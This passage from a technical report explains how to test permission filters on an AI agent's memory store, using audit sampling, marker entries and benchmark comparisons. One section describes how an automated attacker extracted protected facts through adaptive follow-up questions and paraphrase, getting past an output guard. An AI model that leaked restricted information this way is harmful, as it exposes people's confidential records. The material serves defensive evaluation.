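Estimating the number of errors accurately takes much more work, because the uncertainty depends mainly on how many errors the audit finds. To estimate the total to within 20% with 95% confidence, an auditor has to find about 96 errors, which means reading about 96,000 entries.

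Stratified sampling can make better use of the auditor's time. The auditor divides the store into groups, draws a random sample from each and weights each group's results by its size. In risk-based sampling, the auditor reads a larger share of the entries in groups where errors are more likely or would do more harm. At Tarn, these groups could include entries from HR's mailbox, entries that name a person, summaries with a restricted source, and everything from a newly connected folder.

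With $N_h$ entries in group *h*, of which the auditor reads $n_h$ and finds $x_h$ wrong, the estimated total is

$$\hat{E} = \sum_h N_h \, \frac{x_h}{n_h}$$

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 exposed entries are in a high-risk group of 20,000, and the auditor reads 500 entries from each group.

| Group | Entries | Exposed | Audited | Average number found | Upper bound if the audit finds none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
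| High risk | 20,000 | 800 | 500 | 20 | 120 |
| All others | 980,000 | 200 | 500 | 0.1 | 5,880 |

The audit still covers 1,000 entries but finds about 20 errors instead of one. Twenty errors may be enough to identify a cause, such as a folder with incorrect sharing settings, and correct hundreds of entries at once.

The number of errors in the large group is now less certain than before, though. A sample of 500 with no errors still allows for up to 5,880 in the group, and a single error in the sample would represent an estimated 1,960. Lowering the upper limit to 200 would take a clean sample of about 14,700 entries. Risk-based sampling is therefore a good way to find errors to correct, but it isn't enough to show that few remain elsewhere. If a classifier selects the high-risk entries, any it misses end up in the large group, which makes sampling there more important. M2, the failed pressure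 test, could easily be one of the missed entries.

An auditor who wrongly flags 1% of correctly tagged entries would raise about ten false alarms in a random sample of 1,000 and find one real error on average, so a second person should check every flagged entry. Missed errors are harder to notice than false alarms. The human expert in Byun and colleagues' test recognized 76% of the sensitive questions, and an auditor with that success rate would underestimate the number of exposed entries by about a quarter.

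Before seeing the stored tag, an auditor who knows the policy should write down which roles may read the text. A program can then compare the tag with that list and count the extra and missing roles.

To find the wrongly tagged entries that reach people every day, rather than those that are never retrieved, the auditor can draw another sample from the agent's retrieval log. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems in companies, lists the minimum contents of such a log: the query, the identity of the user or agent, the access decision, the numbers and versions of the sources, and a reason code for allowing, denying or redacting. With the version numbers, an auditor can judge the text as it was when the agent retrieved it. Because the log also contains people's questions, it needs its own access rules.

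With pre-filtering, this log doesn't contain the entries the filter withheld, because the search never ranked them. To find false denies, the tester can rerun a sample of questions on a protected copy of the store with the filter turned off. An auditor then checks whether the person should have received any of the entries that appear only in the unfiltered results.

### A full test at Tarn

The test needs a policy oracle, a program that calculates which entries each person may read. A developer should write it from Tarn's written policy without reusing the filter's code, since a mistake in shared code would affect both programs the same way. Liu built two memory stores with separate storage and search code and compared their results. But both stores share the code for the permission rule, so the comparison can't reveal an error in that rule.

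People with the same tenant, roles and clearance have the same permissions under Tarn's read rule, so the oracle needs only one decision per entry for each combination. With 50 combinations and a million entries, that is 50 million decisions, which is few enough to compute in full. The tester can compare them all with the filter's decisions, so this part of the test needs no statistics.

The possible questions are unlimited, so the tester still has to sample them. The tester should run each sampled question through every way of reading the memory, with every combination of permissions, and record what reaches the model's context, the reranker, the cache and the logs.

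Testers should also run the same questions once with the filter off. In Liu's test, 82% of the contexts without permission checks contained a forbidden item, so the questions could reveal a broken filter. If the unfiltered run returns no forbidden items either, a clean result with the filter on is little evidence that the filter works.

Planted marker entries make leaks easier to detect. A tester could invent a sentence such as "The Falkenried valve refit has the internal code 7Q-418" and allow only HR to read it. The code appears nowhere else, so a text search can find it in the agent's context, a log or an answer. The markers have to be about subjects people ask about, because a search for release dates won't return an unrelated sentence even if the filter is broken.

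What the test covers depends on how the marker gets its tag. If the tester sets the tag by hand, a leak suggests a fault in the filter. If the marker arrives through HR's mailbox and the usual software tags it, the same question tests tagging, enforcement and disclosure together. Tarn should run both tests, because the combined test shows whether information leaks in practice and the manual one helps find the cause.

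Testers should also check how the filter performs with wrong tags. The tester changes 1%, 5% and then 10% of the tags in a copy of the store, runs the filter on the altered tags and scores the results against the original tags. Tags that are too open, too strict or missing need separate runs. In experiments in *Protection Is Not One Event*, a filter that released unlabeled documents let through 12.5% of the forbidden documents, which was the share with missing labels. Real errors often come in batches, so one run should give a whole folder the wrong tag.

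Permissions should change while the test is running. Suppose Omar moves from HR to finance at ten o'clock. The tester asks about Dana's leave every minute, both in a session that Omar opened before the change and in a new one, and notes when M3 last appears. Repeating the test with a move from finance to HR measures how long Omar has to wait for an entry he has just gained the right to read. If Tarn imports permissions once a day, the test needs changes at several times of day, because the delay depends on how soon the next import is due.

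*GateMem* includes permission changes in its simulated histories, but as ordinary sentences rather than commands. This makes the test harder, since the agent has to recognize that someone has changed the rules. An agent doesn't need this ability if its company changes permissions only through a directory.

To test derived memories, the tester has the agent summarize a marker together with M1, then summarize that summary. People without access to the marker should receive neither summary. The tester then edits the marker, deletes it, and restores an old backup, repeating the queries after each change. Someone also has to read a sample of the summaries, because a summary may drop the marker's code but keep the confidential fact, and a check for the code would miss it.

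A filter that works with 100 entries may return almost nothing useful with 50,000, as Arceo and Narsing found for post-filtering. The tester should keep the questions the same and add entries in stages up to the size Tarn expects the store to reach. Most of the added entries should resemble the right answers, like the competing facts about other people in Liu's histories, because unrelated text doesn't rank high enough to displace those answers from the results.

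### Reporting false denies beside leaks

For every question, the oracle and an exact search together determine which permitted entries should be in the results. The tester counts the missing entries and records why each is missing, because a wrong tag, a faulty permission check and a poor ranking need different repairs.

An example from *ARBITER* shows how easily these causes can be confused. A sorcerer asks about the spell Lightning Bolt, which the system should block for that role. The search doesn't find the document because its similarity is below the threshold of 0.5, so nothing leaks, but the permission check hasn't blocked anything. Counting this as a successful block makes the filter look better than it is, and counting it as a failure of the permission check would also be misleading.

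*GateMem* reports an over-refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that the agent doesn't answer. It also combines its main results into a single score,

$$\text{MGS} = U \, (1-A)(1-F)$$

where *U* is the share of legitimate requests answered correctly, *A* the rate of access violations and *F* the rate at which deleted information returns. The multiplication prevents an agent from scoring well by refusing everything. But an agent with $U = 0.80$, $A = 0.30$ and $F = 0.10$ gets the same 0.504 as one with $U = 0.56$, $A = 0$ and $F = 0.10$. One breaks the access rules in 30% of tests and the other never does, so a company should compare the separate rates.

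The company also has to decide in advance how many false denies it will accept. Liu fixed his sample size and decision rules before he looked at the results. One rule allowed the permission check to lower recall by at most five percentage points compared with the other designs, and all eight comparisons met it. Liu also hypothesized that the check would reduce the number of answers that substitute a fact about the wrong person. There were 0 such answers with the check and 7 without it, too few to confirm the hypothesis under his rules. A test of 10,000 histories can be large enough to measure what enters the context but too small to measure the effect on a rare error in the answers.

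### Testing the answers

An agent can reveal a forbidden fact even when its context was filtered correctly, for example if a permitted entry hints at that fact. A person or an automated grader therefore has to check whether the agent's answers reveal it.

*MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal memory assistants, grades answers in two steps. A language model first labels each answer as correct disclosure, wrong disclosure, "don't know", refusal or other. A fixed table then determines whether that behaviour was right, given the permission recorded for the fact. The model therefore doesn't have to interpret the access policy, though it can still assign the wrong label.

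The difference between "I don't know" and a refusal matters for confidentiality. *MemArena* counts an answer as a refusal if the assistant confirms that it has the fact but declines to share it because of access restrictions. If Ines asks whether Dana is ill and the agent replies that it can't share Dana's medical records, Ines can guess that Dana is ill. With pre-filtering, the model hasn't seen the record and can truthfully say that it doesn't know.

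*GateMem* counts an access violation if the answer leaks protected information, or if the agent does anything other than refuse or give a redacted answer. An agent that truthfully says it has no memory of the subject therefore fails the test, even though it has leaked nothing. Because the violation rates include such replies as well as leaks, they could overstate the risk of a filter that runs before the model sees the memories.

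Automatic scoring also misses leaks. *Protection Is Not One Event* compares a program that looks for exact answers with human readers who judged whether a response revealed content from its source. The program detected 51.8% of the responses that revealed something and wrongly flagged 3.4% of the others. If *q* is the rate the program measures, the corrected rate is

$$\frac{q - 0.034}{0.518 - 0.034}$$

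A measured rate of 20% would mean a real rate of about 34%, while a measured rate of 3% could consist entirely of false alarms. The correction is rough because it relies on 144 human-rated responses. Another scoring program would need its own error rates.

### Asking more than once

Most people ask again after an unsatisfactory answer. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, an automated attacker could ask up to three questions and adapt each one to the previous replies. An output guard removed any sequence of eight words that matched a protected document. The researchers wrote three factual questions about each document, kept the questions hidden from the attacker, and checked whether the replies contained the answers. The table shows the share of these answers that the attacker recovered from 40 documents.

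| Model | After one question | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.3% | 5.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.8% | 3.3% | 31.7% |

The guard worked as designed, since no reply copied a passage of 20 tokens, but replies still revealed facts by paraphrasing them. With Qwen3-8B, the percentages correspond to 4, 6 and 58 of 120 facts, so a test with one question would have missed nearly all of the leaked facts. Most of the increase came with the third question, which suggests that its wording mattered more than the number of attempts.

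A model may already know some of the facts it reveals in a test. Qwen3-8B revealed 62.7% of the facts from Wikipedia and 24.4% of those from scientific papers, and it may have learned some of the Wikipedia facts in training. On a separate set of ordinary questions, its answer recall was 24.2% without any documents. A disclosure test therefore needs a control run in which the tester removes the protected entry and asks the same questions. In a longer experiment with up to seven questions and no defence, the share of facts Qwen3-8B recovered was 43.3 percentage points higher with the document present than with it removed. Testers can also avoid the problem by using invented marker facts, which the model can't have learned elsewhere.

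The output guard works after the model has read the document. When the researchers also filtered documents by permission before the model saw them, recovery after three questions fell from 48.3% to 22.5%. Much of the remaining recovery presumably came from documents the user was allowed to ask about but not quote. Repeated questions can't make a fixed permission check release an entry, but a user can use them to reach other search paths or combine hints from several permitted entries. Tarn should therefore test whole conversations as well as single questions, and treat each conversation as one trial in the statistics.

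### How researchers test protection now

*Protection Is Not One Event* reviews 118 studies, found in a literature search up to July 2026, of defences for systems that answer from retrieved documents. Two of 32 trained annotators coded each study, and they agreed closely on what it mainly measured (kappa 0.867). Twenty-six studies mainly measured access, meaning whether a system blocks restricted documents or refuses to answer from them. Only 21 mainly measured whether protected content appeared in answers or could be reconstructed.

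Across all 118 studies, the attacker's opportunities to ask questions were:

| What the attacker could do | Studies |
|---|---|
| Ask one question | 51 |
| Ask several questions fixed in advance | 31 |
| Ask no questions during the test | 25 |
| Ask several questions and adapt them to the replies | 11 |

The annotators had high concerns about how 72 of the studies handled uncertainty, because these studies reported single figures without confidence intervals, repeated runs or statistical tests. They had some concern about the independence of 109 studies, because researchers nearly always tested their own defence against attacks they had set up themselves. Only 16 studies involved an authorized user, although this is the ordinary case in a company where everyone has a login.

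In 108 studies (92%), the researchers reported that their defence improved protection. Among the access studies, the share was 96%. According to the survey, these shares are high partly because the tests were easy. Publication bias may also contribute, because studies of defences that don't help are less likely to be published.

The test material can also make protection look easy. The most common collections were Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, which contain general questions and web or encyclopedia text. The most common collection with private records, the Enron emails, appeared in only 12 studies. General text can be adequate for checking whether a filter applies its tags, because any text can be tagged as restricted, but it is much less useful for testing whether a tagger recognizes confidential material.

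These counts cover many kinds of defence, including watermarks and protection against planted documents, so they aren't specific to access filters. Adaptive questions matter less for a fixed rule at the database than for a model that decides from the conversation. But missing confidence intervals are a problem for every kind of filter, especially when the reported leak rate is zero.

### Benchmarks of organizational permissions

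Companies rarely publish their documents together with their access rules, so researchers have built artificial versions of both. Most of the resulting benchmarks test whether a language model can apply permissions, not whether a memory filter works.

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) extends Spider and BIRD, two collections of questions that a model answers by writing database queries. It adds PostgreSQL permissions for individual tables and columns, and the model has to answer when the role allows it and refuse otherwise. It compares approaches including simple prompting and a pipeline in which a second step checks the first one's output. Explicit permissions are useful for testing because a program can work out the correct decision without judging the meaning of a text. Tarn's memory entries are less cleanly divided, since one sentence can contain both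 a release date and a medical condition.

*Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) tests classifiers and models trained to answer according to a role, including under attempts to manipulate them. For one of its two datasets, the researchers grouped existing instructions by similarity and assigned roles to the groups, so a model can do well on it just by recognizing the topic. Klisura and colleagues also criticize the paper's datasets as small and simplified.

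OrgAccess, by Sanyal and colleagues (2025), is a much larger benchmark. Professionals from several industries helped choose its 40 types of permission, such as limits on budgets, regions or access for outside suppliers. A model receives a user's permissions and a request, then outputs a decision of full access, partial access or rejection. The table gives accuracy for Mistral Small 3.1 and the range of F1 scores across the three decisions for two larger models.

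| Difficulty | Permissions to combine | Test items | Mistral Small 3.1, accuracy | GPT-4.1, F1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 40,000 | 66% | 0.72 to 0.86 | 0.72 to 0.81 |
| Medium | 3 | 10,000 | 49% | 0.61 to 0.68 | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| Hard | 5 | 20,000 | 22% | 0.25 to 0.27 | 0.24 to 0.28 |

According to the benchmark paper, models have serious difficulty combining permissions. The tested models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But accuracy on the hard cases is so low that the reference answers deserve scrutiny too. Choosing at random among three decisions would be right 33% of the time, so a model with 22% accuracy systematically disagrees with the reference answers.

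Mistral Small 3.1 generated the test items and their expected responses from examples written by people, but in the hard set it later agreed with those responses in only about a fifth of cases. Experts reviewed the explanations for all 20,000 hard items and had about 750 corrected or rewritten. That is less than 4%, far too few to explain the disagreement. The models may have misread the instructions, for example by choosing partial access too often, as the creators report, or many of the expected responses may be wrong. To find out, people who know the permissions could judge a random sample of hard items without seeing the expected responses.

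The 20,000 hard items come from 200 combinations of permissions, with 100 items for each. If a model misapplies one combination, it may get most of those 100 items wrong, so the test could be closer to 200 independent cases than to 20,000.
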